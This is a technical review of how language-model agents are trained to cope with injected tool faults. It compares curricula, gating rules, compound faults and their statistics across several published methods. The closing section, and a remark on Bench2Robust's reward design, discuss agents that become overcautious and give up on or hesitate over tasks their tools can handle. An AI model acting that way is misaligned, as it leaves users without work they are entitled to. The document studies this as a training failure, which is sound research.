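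GRPO and its relatives score an agent's attempts at a task by comparing them with one another, which creates a problem here because only some of the attempts contain noise. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts and succeeds in six of the eight without noise and two of the eight with noise. In a single group, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. NoisyAgent calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each half. A success without noise then gets +0.58 and a success with noise gets +1.73, so the rarer success counts three times as much. A failure without noise gets −1.73, and a failure with noise gets −0.58.

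The two halves also give the robustness gap for each type of noise. The trainer raises the difficulty only after this gap falls below 0.05. For tools, higher difficulty raises only the fault rate. The four kinds of tool noise are fixed, and the curriculum doesn't need to rank them.

A gap of 0.05 is hard to measure precisely. A batch of 32 tasks with 64 attempts each has 2,048 attempts. If a tenth of them contain noise, spread evenly over seven types, each type gets about 29. At a success rate near 50%, the gap measured from one batch has a standard error of about 9 points, so a true gap of 15 points would measure below 5 points in about one batch in seven. Averaging over more batches would help, but the researchers don't specify how many they use. Their appendix gives a different set-up, with 16 tasks and 32 attempts each, which would double the standard error for one batch.

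### Results for the two model sizes

Chen, Cai and colleagues trained the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 on tasks from six domains, then tested them on AgentNoiseBench, which adds user and tool noise to two existing benchmarks. The most informative comparison is between NoisyAgent and models trained with the same algorithm, GSPO (a relative of GRPO), but without noise. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts under noise, averaged over four test runs.

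| Domain | 8B, trained without noise | 8B, NoisyAgent | 32B, trained without noise | 32B, NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.80 | 36.40 | 37.72 | 43.20 |
| Airline | 32.50 | 38.00 | 39.00 | 46.00 |
| Telecom | 34.43 | 38.38 | 39.25 | 43.42 |
| Food delivery | 16.00 | 21.50 | 23.75 | 28.75 |
| In-store services | 15.00 | 16.25 | 17.50 | 22.00 |
| Travel | 2.75 | 4.75 | 7.50 | 9.50 |
| Average | 22.1 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 32.1 |

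NoisyAgent did better in all twelve comparisons. For the smaller model, it had about 85 more successes in roughly 2,300 attempts, a lead of nearly three standard errors. It also did slightly better on tests without noise, by an average of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger one. But the twelve comparisons involve only a few trained models, and the researchers don't report how many times they repeated the training. They also trained and tested with user noise, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the gain concerns tool faults.

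NoisyAgent looks less impressive at closing the robustness gap. Averaged over the six domains, the smaller model's gap was 4.5 points before training, 6.5 after training without noise and 4.1 after NoisyAgent. The larger model's gaps were 7.2, 8.5 and 5.6. Training without noise widened the gap because it improved noise-free performance more than performance under noise, and NoisyAgent prevented this. In the retail domain, the smaller model's gap was 11.2 points both before training and after NoisyAgent, because its scores with and without noise both rose by 12.3 points.

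On these benchmarks, the untrained smaller model would already pass a 5-point gate. Its gap on the travel tasks is only one point, because it succeeds in 1.75% of attempts without noise and 0.75% with noise. The gate uses training tasks rather than these benchmarks, but its rule doesn't guard against such low success rates on those tasks either.

### How much the gate adds

The team retrained the smaller model with one part of the method removed each time and tested it on the food-delivery tasks to find out which parts matter.

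| Version | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Constant noise level | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise in training | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

The full method scores 5.5 points higher than training without noise. A constant noise level accounts for 4 of those points, and the gated schedule adds the other 1.5. Adding noise to every attempt gives worse results than training without noise, and the researchers think this is because uncontrolled noise destabilizes training. That version also has no noise-free attempts for comparison, so its gate can't have worked as described.

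Four test runs are too few to establish a difference of 1.5 points. All the scores are multiples of 0.25, which fits 100 tasks with four attempts each. On that reading, the full method succeeded in 86 of 400 attempts and the version with constant noise in 80. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, nearly twice the difference. A gap of this size would need about 5,600 attempts with each version to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

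This calculation treats the attempts as independent, though attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. On the other hand, both versions faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison a little more precise. A larger uncertainty is how much two models trained with the same recipe can differ, which could easily be a point or two. The four runs don't measure this because they repeat only the test, not the training.

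Even a reliable 1.5-point difference would not show that the gate itself helps. The version without a schedule keeps the noise at one level, so it lacks both the gradual increase and the link to the agent's performance. The team didn't test a schedule that raised the noise every ten steps regardless of the agent's success rate, which might do just as well.

### The five phases of Bench2Robust

In Bench2Robust, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues instead keep the fault rate at 40% of calls throughout the curriculum. They change the limit on faults per episode and the mix of the three scenarios, in which the agent has to retry, switch tools or stop.

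| Phase | Most faults per episode | Share of retry, switch and stop episodes | Condition for the next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% | Average reward above 0.25 for three iterations |
| 2 | 2 | 80%, 20%, 0% | Switching rate and completion rate both above 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 60%, 40%, 0% | Same as in phase 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 40%, 50%, 10% | Agent hands over more than half of the stop episodes, takes fewer than 15 turns and gets no worse at the other two scenarios |
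| 5 | 5 | 30%, 45%, 25% | None; training ends early if the agent keeps handing over too many tasks |

The untrained model probably met some of these gate conditions from the start. With the extra tools, it completes 31.9% of the held-out test tasks at the five-fault limit, more than the 25% that phases 2 and 3 require. The phase 1 reward threshold of 0.25 is also low. A completed task earns 1 point, with a deduction for episodes longer than 12 turns, and a failed one earns up to 0.3 points for the share of required actions that the agent got right. Half of the 16 attempts at each task contain no faults, and the untrained model completes about 64% of tasks without faults. If the average reward covers all 16 attempts, it would therefore start above the threshold. Training may have had to wait only for the agent to start switching tools and handing over hopeless cases.

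The switching rate is also a weak test of skill, because an agent can switch when a retry would have worked. The researchers describe their thresholds as diagnostics and don't claim that passing them shows mastery of a phase. The reward gives no points for stopping correctly, because they feared such points would teach the agent to give up too soon.

### Training and the memory aid

During training, the agent's prompt contained a block of text called Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists which tools can replace which, gives rules such as "retry at least once before other options", and estimates how often an episode still succeeds after a given tool returns a given error. Each estimate comes from counting past successes and failures. If the count starts at one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the agent then completes 6 of 20 episodes in which a tool timed out, the estimate is 7/22,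 or 32%.

The team tested the model with and without this aid to see how much of the benefit it keeps unaided. The figures are the percentages of the 402 held-out tasks that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 completed, averaged over five test runs.

| Model | Working tools | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Untrained, with memory aid | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
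| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained, with memory aid | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Training alone raised completion under faults by 6.3 points with the original tools, while the memory aid alone raised it by 16.8. With the aid, training added another 3.9 points with the original tools and 1.9 with the extra ones. The 1.9-point gain is well within the variation between test runs, whose standard deviation is up to 3 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training raised completion from 33.3% to 37.4%, and the aid alone raised it to 39.3%.

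After each test episode, the team updated the aid's estimates according to whether the agent had passed, and used the new estimates in the next episode. A deployed agent would often lack this advantage, because outside a benchmark somebody would have to check whether each task had succeeded. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the untrained model completed 41.6% with this updating and 37.8% with the estimates held fixed.

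The 6.3-point gain is large compared with the variation between test runs, so this trained model is better than the untrained one. It is less certain that the recipe reliably produces such a model, because the team trained each model only once. The gain was also smaller in other domains, at 2.7 points on 584 airline tasks and 1.5 points on 200 function-calling tasks, and neither clearly exceeds what chance alone could produce. On telecom tasks the difference was under one point.

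None of the Bench2Robust experiments isolates the curriculum. The closest one compares models on the full task set, which includes the 937 tasks used in training. Completion under faults was 23.2% for the untrained model, 23.0% after an ordinary GRPO run, and 45.9% after the complete recipe. But only the complete recipe included the memory aid, and the untrained model reached 41.6% with that aid. An experiment isolating the curriculum would start a model in phase 5 and keep everything else the same.

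Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also trained with a 40% fault rate and then tested at lower rates. The trained model with the memory aid completed 62.2% of tasks at a 5% fault rate and 61.4% at 10%, close to its 63.9% with working tools. The untrained model without the aid scored 9 and 12 points lower at those two fault rates. In this single test run, the agent trained at a high fault rate still did well at lower rates, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the aid.

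### Training on disturbances without a gate

The AgentRobustBench paper by Zhou and colleagues provides a comparison with fixed randomization. Its training recipe, ToolRL-DR, adapts an existing recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model by replacing the clean training examples with disturbed ones. It draws the disturbances uniformly from 16 types, including typos in the user's request, misleading tool descriptions and extra tools with the same name as the correct one. The mix stays the same throughout training, without a performance gate or a set order.

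The researchers deliberately left runtime errors, such as timeouts and expired credentials, out of the training. The model trained on clean examples scored 31.5 points lower on tasks with a runtime error than on clean tasks. After training on the 16 other disturbances, the gap was 23.1 points, about 27% smaller. They attribute this to more persistent retrying. The improvement was statistically significant (paired test, p < 0.001).

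But the base model already had a gap of 23.7 points before either kind of training. As with NoisyAgent, training on clean tasks widened the gap, and training with disturbances brought it back to about where it had started. Accuracy on tasks with a runtime error followed a similar pattern, at about 37% for the base model, 32% for the model trained on clean examples, and 41% for the model trained on disturbances.

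The transfer to unseen errors is encouraging, but training on the errors themselves helps more. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained on two groups of disturbances and tested on a third, misleading tool metadata. Accuracy on the third group rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when training included all three groups. Training on the other two groups therefore gave a little over a third of the gain from training on all three.

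*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. It injected failures into recorded episodes of tool use, and GPT-5 rewrote each episode from the point of failure to show a recovery. A model then learned to imitate more than 50,000 of these episodes, with extra weight on the recovery steps. The data were prepared before training started, so a performance gate had no role.

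PALADIN also looks up each error at test time in a collection of more than 55 example failures and applies the matching recovery. With this lookup, a trained 12-billion-parameter Gemma model recovered from 89.7% of failures, compared with 61.4% without the lookup and 23.8% for the untrained model. Training therefore accounts for more than half of the gain, a better result than in Bench2Robust. However, GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results against written guidelines for good recoveries. An agent that imitates GPT-5's style of recovery probably scores well for that reason alone.

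These methods all invent their faults or take them from a list, whereas *Agent-Reflex* (2026) collects them from agent runs. It replays agents on nine public benchmarks and records 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510, about one in seven, are errors. It sorts these errors into eight families and injects them into simulated environments modelled on 557 widely used MCP servers, balancing the families so that the agent gets enough practice with the rare ones. Recording real errors makes each injected fault more realistic, but balancing the families means that the mix in training no longer matches how often the errors occurred. The collection also misses silent faults, because they produce no error message.

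### A gate where difficulty has an order

The best evidence for gating language-model training comes from puzzles. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 programs that generate problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. Each program has a whole-number difficulty level, and harder levels contain the easier ones. For example, anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten, because adding a number to a list of ten makes it a list of eleven.

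Training starts with the easiest level of each program. From then on, RLVE works as follows:

1. The trainer draws the difficulty of each problem uniformly from the program's current range of levels.
2. It counts the model's correct answers at the highest level only.
3. After a minimum number of attempts, it compares the accuracy there with a threshold, 90% in the researchers' illustration.
4. If the model passes, the highest level rises by one. Either way, the count starts again.
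5. Once the range reaches a set width, the lowest level rises too, so that easy problems drop out.

If the range is three levels wide and its top level has just risen to 5, the model practises on levels 3 to 5. Each program has its own range, as each parameter does in ADR, and both methods test performance at the edge of the range. Unlike ADR, RLVE uses ordinary training attempts for the test and never moves the range back down.

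Zeng and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data. RLVE raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the computation. The two runs differed in their training problems as well as in the gate, so the researchers also compared gated difficulty with fixed difficulty ranges on the same program. Gated difficulty did better both on that program and on 50 programs the model had never seen. The fixed ranges either became too easy early on or were too hard for efficient learning.

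The researchers attribute this to the share of problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail, which the gate kept highest. The model learns nothing from a problem when all attempts get the same reward. The same reasoning may explain why a gate matters less for NoisyAgent, which makes many attempts at each task and so can still learn something from a fault mix that is too hard. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts under noise has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, compared with 34% in eight attempts.

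*CHART* (2026) offers further support for schedules, though in a different area. It trains search agents on several harnesses in rotation, where a harness is the prompt and surrounding software through which a model acts. *CHART* reports that the agent's behavior carries over to new harnesses when training follows a schedule, but not when it uses a static mixture. This result does not show whether a performance gate helps.

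### The methods next to ADR

| Method | What becomes harder | Score at the gate | Can difficulty fall again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | Each end of each range, separately | Average successes at that end; 20 of 50 or more to widen | Yes, at an average of 10 or fewer |
| NoisyAgent | Rate of each type of tool noise, and the share of attempts with noise | Robustness gap below 0.05 | No rule for lowering it |
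| Bench2Robust | Fault limit and scenario mix, together in five phases | Reward, switching, completion and handover rates | No return to an earlier phase |
| ToolRL-DR | Nothing | None | Difficulty is constant |
| PALADIN | Nothing | None | The data are fixed in advance |
| RLVE | Top level of each puzzle type | Accuracy at the top level, for example 90% | No, and the lowest level rises too |

ADR narrows a range when the agent fails at its boundary, so its next boundary tests would detect and undo an increase triggered by a lucky result. None of the gated language-model methods backs off, so such an increase is permanent. In RLVE the damage is limited because the model still gets problems from the levels just below the top one. In NoisyAgent, a lucky batch raises the fault rate for good, and the only protection is the noise-free attempts, which make up at least half of the total.

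A direct test of the gate would compare two agents on the same schedule. The first would train on the gated curriculum, and the second would get each increase in fault severity at the same training step as the first, whatever its own success rate. If the second agent does as well, the gradual increase is enough and the gate only helps choose the schedule. Each version would need several training runs. A run of NoisyAgent's smaller model takes three to five days on 32 graphics processors, so five runs of each version would take roughly 23,000 to 38,000 processor-hours. Bench2Robust would be an easier place to start, since it trained its 4-billion-parameter model on eight processors and its schedule has only four transitions to copy.

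## What happens when several faults are widened at once?

ADR's boundary test sets one parameter to the edge of its range and draws all the others from their current ranges. An agent passes if it does well enough on average under these conditions, so it can pass every such test and still fail whenever two parameters are at their extremes together.

In a simplified example, an agent has 65 seconds to complete a task that takes five tool calls in sequence. The trainer randomizes two faults. Every response takes between 2 and 10 seconds, and zero, one or two calls return an error and must be repeated. An error takes as long to arrive as an answer, and the agent fails only if it runs out of time.

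| Response time | Errors | Calls needed | Total time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 | 5 | 50 seconds | Finishes |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 7 | 14 seconds | Finishes |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 7 | 70 seconds | Runs out of time |

In the boundary test at 10 seconds, the number of errors varies at random, and the agent fails only when there are two, which is a third of the time. In the test with two errors, it fails only when responses take longer than about 9.3 seconds, or 9% of the time. With a gate at 60% success, both bounds pass and the trainer makes both faults worse, although the agent always fails when a 10-second response coincides with two errors. This interaction lowers both scores, but its effect is diluted because each score averages over the other fault's range.

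### How rarely severe settings coincide

With five independent uniform ranges, all five parameters lie in their top tenth in one episode out of 100,000 (0.1 to the fifth power). Boundary tests that fix one parameter at its upper bound improve the odds a little, to one in 10,000, because only the other four have to land in their top tenth.

Training runs for language-model agents have too few episodes for such rare combinations to come up often. The Bench2Robust recipe of Chen, Nguyen and colleagues has 937 training tasks, 16 attempts at each and three passes through the data, or about 45,000 episodes. If half of those were boundary tests, as in OpenAI's set-up, and the trainer randomized five parameters, the run would contain about one episode with all five near their worst. A particular pair of faults would be near its worst much more often. Both are in their top tenth in one ordinary episode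 out of 100, and in one out of ten tests that fix either of them at its upper bound.

Severe faults often share a cause. An overloaded service, for instance, is slow and returns errors at the same time. If faults were independent in deployment too, a combination that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would hardly be worth practising.

### Equal steps in the fault rate

Even a single fault rate combines faults, because it applies to every call. In an episode with *n* calls and a fault rate *f*, the chance of at least one fault is $1 - (1 - f)^n$. For 20 calls, this gives:

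| Fault rate per call | Episodes with at least one fault | Episodes with at least two | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 26% | 1 |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 2 |
| 15% | 96% | 82% | 3 |
| 20% | 99% | 93% | 4 |

Equal increases in the fault rate therefore raise difficulty by unequal amounts. For an agent that fails at the first fault, going from 0 to 5% causes almost two thirds of the drop in performance, and going from 15% to 20% adds very little. For an agent that survives one fault but not two, the largest drop comes between 5% and 10%. The untrained model in Bench2Robust lost 11 points at a 5% rate and only 4 more at 10%, so it looks more like an agent that fails at the first fault.

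A trainer could instead raise the share of disturbed episodes in equal steps. For 20-call tasks, shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% correspond to fault rates of 1.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% and 7.7%. For five-call tasks, the same shares need rates from 4.4% to 27.5%, so a trainer with tasks of mixed length would have to set a separate rate for each length.

Recovery also adds calls, and each extra call can fail. In Gupta's experiments, the simpler of two agent designs made 1.2 extra calls per fault and the more complex one made 1.8. At a 20% fault rate and 1.2 extra calls per fault, a 20-call task grows to about 26 calls with about five faults, though an agent that gives up early encounters fewer.

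### The cost of testing every bound

With 12 parameters, two bounds each and 50 episodes per bound, ADR needs 1,200 episodes before every bound has had one chance to move. With the 240 episodes per bound that Akkaya and colleagues used, it needs 5,760.

A robot simulator needs little compute to produce an episode, but a large model has to generate and read the text of an agent's episodes. In Bench2Robust, an episode with faults used about 70,000 tokens with the untrained model and 117,000 with the trained model and its memory aid. A round of 1,200 episodes would therefore use 84 to 140 million tokens. It would also use nearly as many episodes as five training updates of 256 episodes each. Using half of the 45,000 episodes for boundary tests would allow about 19 rounds, fewer than the fifty steps that the upper bound on cube size moved during the robot-hand project.

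Shorter tasks cost much less. Gupta's episodes used about 2,500 tokens each, so 1,200 of them would have cost about 30 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $24 with GPT-4o at his late-2024 prices.

Boundary episodes also serve as training data, so they are not all overhead. But each one yields only a pass or a fail, which carries less information than the robot hand's count of up to 50 successes. With 50 episodes per bound, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and an agent whose true success rate is 60% would pass a 70% threshold in about one test out of ten. A trainer can save episodes by keeping the lower bounds at zero, the mildest fault rate, and testing only the 12 upper bounds, which takes 600 episodes per round.

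### Tool faults that make each other worse

ADR handles delays and the client's timeout badly if it adjusts their ranges separately. Suppose responses take 2 to 20 seconds and the timeout is between 10 and 30 seconds. In ordinary episodes, about 14% of calls time out. In a boundary test with 20-second responses, 50% time out, and in one with a 10-second timeout, 56% do. If the agent fails either test, ADR narrows the range at whichever bound fills its buffer first, although the problem is the combination of delay and timeout. A trainer can avoid this by randomizing the ratio of delay to timeout as a single parameter.

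Retries can make a rate limit worse, because an agent that repeats a rejected call at once may use up more of its allowance or prolong the block. Agent software can also add its own retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists several examples, including a plugin for Google's agent kit that retries a failed tool up to three times. If a framework retries each rejected call three times without telling the model, and the model makes the call three times, the service receives 12 requests for one lookup.

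The Bench2Robust injector has no such memory, so a rate-limit error is no more likely after ten rapid requests than after one. The reward does discourage repeated calls, since three identical calls in an episode halve it and four reduce it to zero. This penalty also applies to correct recovery, so an agent that meets two faults in a row on the same tool and succeeds on the third try loses half its reward if it repeated the call unchanged.

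*Same Error, Different Recovery* cites MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that runs tasks against production tool servers, which return real rate limits and mismatched data formats. Nobody controls when these faults occur, so a trainer couldn't widen them.

One outage can also take down several tools. Suppose an agent can look up a product with either of two tools, and each is down in 5% of episodes. If the outages are independent, both tools are down in one episode out of 400. Now suppose both tools read from the same database, which is down in 4% of episodes, and each tool fails on its own in about 1% of the rest. Each tool is still down 5% of the time, but both are down in 4% of episodes, 16 times as often. Each tool's failure log looks the same in both cases, and a boundary test on either tool's fault rate gives the same result if the injector draws outages independently.

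This affects how agents learn to switch tools. The switch scenario in Bench2Robust blocks one tool, while its substitute, which gets the same data through a different query, has only random faults. In a real shop, a broken product database would probably disable both tools, and the agent should then stop.

### Limits on the number of faults

The simplest protection against unsolvable combinations of faults is a fault budget. By default, Bench2Robust allows at most five faults per episode and two in a row on one tool. Blocked tools don't count towards either limit, so an episode that requires switching tools can still combine a persistent fault with five transient ones.

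Tighter or looser limits made little difference to the untrained model at a 40% fault rate, but they did matter to the trained model with the memory aid:

| Most faults per episode | Most in a row on one tool | Untrained model | Trained model with memory aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% |

With training and the aid, the model did 8 points better under the tightest limits than under the default. The advantage of training and aid together was 20 to 28 points at every setting, so it doesn't depend on the budget. The differences between the two looser settings could be due to chance.

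Part of the explanation is how often each fault budget takes effect. In an episode with ten tool calls and a 40% fault rate, a budget of three prevents at least one further fault in about 62% of episodes, a budget of five in 17%, and a budget of seven in 1%. Raising the budget from five to seven therefore changes few such episodes.

The limit on consecutive faults probably matters more for an agent that retries. When the limit is one, the call after a fault always works, and the memory aid includes an instruction to retry at least once. Because the team changed both limits together, the results don't show the effect of each one separately.

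An agent can learn the patterns that fault budgets create. If at most two faults can occur in a row, a third attempt never meets a random fault after two failures, whereas independent faults at a 40% rate would hit three attempts in a row 6.4% of the time. The end of a long episode is also safer than its beginning, because no random faults remain after the fifth. An agent with 20 calls would typically reach the fifth fault around the twelfth or thirteenth call, so it would get little practice with faults in its last steps, where it may be placing the order or sending the refund. A trainer can spread faults more evenly by choosing their number and positions before the episode starts.

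### Sampling combinations deliberately

Budgets remove combinations of faults that are too hard, but they don't add the combinations a real outage would cause. To include those, the trainer has to draw faults jointly. The robot hand is a small precedent, because Akkaya and colleagues added two kinds of random error to the policy's observations, one constant for a whole episode and one that changed at every step. The constant error shifts every reading in the episode in the same direction, as a badly calibrated sensor would.

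The equivalent for tools is a hidden condition that the injector draws once per episode, such as "the product database is down", and that affects every dependent tool. The probability that an outage spreads from one tool to related tools can be a separate parameter between 0 and 1, and ADR could widen its range like any other. At 0 the faults are independent, and at 1 all related tools fail together. Someone has to map which tools share a service, but that is easier than ranking fault kinds by difficulty.

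Software testers have long had to search for failures that only a combination of faults triggers. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which covers faults in the messages between cooperating agents, describes two earlier approaches. FATE explores combinations of failures by injecting them where a program reads and writes data. Lineage-driven fault injection starts from the outcome and targets the dependencies whose disruption is most likely to invalidate it. For a tool-using agent, the lineage method would trace the calls a correct answer relied on, look for other routes to the same answer, and break them all together.

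Pairwise testing needs no such trace. It rests on the idea that many software failures need only one or two particular settings to appear, so a small set of tests that covers every pair of settings will catch most of them. Three on-off faults have eight possible combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Slow responses | Server errors | Stale records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
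| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For any two of the three columns, the four rows contain all four possibilities: both off, both on, and either one alone. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of faults. Twelve on-off faults have 4,096 combinations, but seven tests can cover every pair. At 50 episodes per test, that is 350 episodes, fewer than the 600 needed to test the 12 upper bounds one at a time.

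The method suits agents less well than ordinary software. A program without bugs usually passes all seven tests, so a single failure is informative. A compact set of tests for 12 faults switches on about half of them in a typical test, and an agent's failure under six severe faults at once tells us very little about any pair. Testing each of the 66 pairs separately, with the other faults at ordinary levels, avoids this problem but takes 3,300 episodes. A compromise is to test only pairs with a plausible reason to interact, such as slow responses and errors, or faults in a tool and its substitute. Four such pairs take 200 episodes.

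### Tests of compound faults in agents

Of existing benchmarks, Gupta's ReliabilityBench comes closest to testing combined stress, though only one of its two stresses is a tool fault. The other changes the wording of the task, with synonyms, reordered instructions, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, with and without faults at the medium rate. He also compared two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a review of the agent's own failures.

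Gemini's success rate fell about 13 points, from 96.88% to 84.0%, when the heaviest rewording was combined with faults, but the experiment can't settle whether the two stresses compound. The 96.88% baseline corresponds to 155 successes in 160 episodes. Each combination of wording and fault level had only 80 episodes, so the baseline must pool runs with and without faults. In separate comparisons, rewording lowered success by 8.8 points, and faults lowered it by 7.5 points with ReAct and 10 with Reflexion. Adding the rewording loss to the average fault loss gives about 17.5 points, which would suggest that the stresses overlap instead of compounding if the baseline were reliable.

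Gupta also compared single kinds of fault with a mixture, using 80 episodes for each. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts only, 97.5% with partial responses only, 93.75% with rate limits only and 96.25% with the mixture. He suggests that variety may help agents adapt, because the mixture did better than rate limits alone. A simpler explanation is that the mixture draws one kind of fault per call, so its score should be close to the average of the three single-fault scores, which is 96.7%. The best and worst scores also differ by only four episodes.

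Few of these episodes contained two faults. The medium profile disturbs 17.5% of calls, so a task with four calls has about a 14% chance of two or more faults. Gupta's heavy profile includes cascading failures, but he tests only up to the medium one. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies reliability over longer tasks, notes that ReliabilityBench covers only two models and short tasks. Both models date from 2024, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

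Most other benchmarks test faults separately. *AgentCheck* (2026) scores agents on twelve types of fault, one type at a time, with ten tests of each, and the average scores range from 4.2 to 10 out of 10. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, reports robustness to faults, structural changes and prompt changes in separate columns. Separate scores are useful for finding a weak spot, but an agent's scores on timeouts and on stale records don't determine how well it does when both occur.

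Iannillo and colleagues tested agents on the fault mixture they had calibrated to public bug reports. The average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23, and by 57% among the set-ups that finished both with and without faults. This is a much larger loss than Gupta reported, and the high share of persistent faults probably explains much of it. The pooled score doesn't show how much the fault combinations contributed.

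Kraishan's design would be a good starting point for measuring directly whether faults compound, because his injector fires one fault once, at a controlled step, and he compares the result with fault-free runs. A compound version would have four conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, and both. His recovery rates for the first three were 63.3%, 59.6% and 39.9%. If the two faults lowered recovery independently, the rate with both would be 0.596 × 0.399 / 0.633, or about 37.6%, and a clearly lower rate would mean that they compound. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 10 points below 37.6%, the experiment would need about 460 runs in each condition, or about 1,850 in total for one pair of faults.

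## Can training with too many faults harm an agent?

Too many faults in training can harm an agent in three ways. It may complete too few tasks to learn from the rewards. It may become overcautious and hesitate, double-check or give up even when its tools work. It may also learn sensible responses to the training faults but then expect real faults to be as frequent and last as long. Tests with working tools can reveal the first two problems, but the third shows up only when the test faults differ from those in training.

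### Over-randomization in robots

In Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing experiment, policies trained on the full randomization ranges from the start clearly failed to learn and did far worse than policies trained without any randomization.

Overcaution is harder to identify. Handa and colleagues' ADR policies moved less smoothly and with closed fingers, which looks like caution, but they also outscored the policies trained with hand-tuned ranges.

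Randomization is sometimes unnecessary. Earlier work on Laikago, a four-legged robot, had suggested that walking policies needed randomized physics or further adaptation on the robot. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2021) transferred policies to Laikago directly from simulation without either, for various gaits, speeds and stepping frequencies. This shows that randomization was unnecessary for one robot, not that it does harm.

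Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much performance the method can cost in theory. They treat the simulator as a set of *M* environments, one of which matches the real world, and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set. The cost is

$$\text{Gap} = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

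where $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is the return of the best possible policy for the real environment over an episode of *H* steps, and $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the return of the policy from randomized training.

The gap depends on whether the policy has memory. A policy with memory can work out which environment it is in if the environments differ clearly, and the gap then hardly grows with the episode length *H*. If the environments are hard to tell apart, the gap for a policy with memory grows at most roughly with the square root of *H*, so the average loss per step still shrinks in longer episodes. Without memory, the gap can grow in proportion to *H*. The bounds also grow with *M*, because a wider set leaves more possibilities to rule out.

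Suppose an agent meets 20 faults in an episode and, depending on the environment, either retrying always fixes them or only switching tools does. A policy without memory that picks either response at random gets about 10 wrong. A policy with memory gets at most one wrong, because the first result shows which environment it is in. This is consistent with the robot arm results of Peng and colleagues, in which memory improved performance after randomized training.

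A language-model agent has this kind of memory because its context contains the whole episode. But the proof also assumes that the policy can get from any state to any other in limited time, so no mistake is final. An agent that refunds the wrong customer may be unable to reverse the refund. The theory also assumes that training finds the best policy, so it doesn't cover failures to learn.

### Noise in every attempt

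In the ablation for NoisyAgent, Chen, Cai and colleagues found that adding noise to every training attempt gave worse results than adding none. The agent trained this way appears to have failed to learn. On food-delivery tasks without noise, it scored only one point above the untrained model, while ordinary training added 7.5 points. An overcautious agent might well have scored below the untrained model.

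The ablation doesn't directly test the team's explanation that training became unstable. The damage could also come from a shortage of useful comparisons, because the trainer discards any group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. The untrained model seems to have almost no chance of solving most tasks. It succeeded in 11.75% of noisy attempts. If its chance of success were the same for every task, it would have solved 39% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but it solved 18%. Without noise it solved 22%, so noise removes only a few tasks from the useful set, and losing them can explain at most part of the damage.

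Noise also makes it harder to tell which decisions matter. Suppose one approach solves a task in 60% of attempts and another solves it in 20%. If noise halves both rates, to 30% and 10%, the trainer needs about three times as many attempts to tell the approaches apart with the same confidence. If some attempts are free of noise, the agent can still learn the task itself from the clearer comparison.

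Chen, Cai and colleagues note that even with the full method, the agent's scores can dip slightly when moderate noise first appears, before the agent adapts. Someone who judged the method during that dip might have abandoned it.

Training for Bench2Robust collapsed in another way when Chen, Nguyen and colleagues left out their penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. The collapse came within 25 to 30 iterations, as the rate of repeated calls passed 80%. Retrying is the right response to most of their injected faults, so the agent may have learned to repeat calls too readily. But reinforcement learning without such a penalty can also collapse for reasons unrelated to faults.

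### The cost when tools work

The success rates mostly suggest that training with faults does no lasting harm. When tools worked, fault training barely changed success in Bench2Robust, and NoisyAgent slightly outperformed training without noise. For ToolRL-DR, the accuracies and gaps that Zhou and colleagues report imply about 64% accuracy on clean tasks, whether the model trained on disturbed or clean examples. ToolRL-DR disturbs every training example, so noise throughout training isn't always harmful. But its disturbances exclude failed tool calls and are probably milder than NoisyAgent's.

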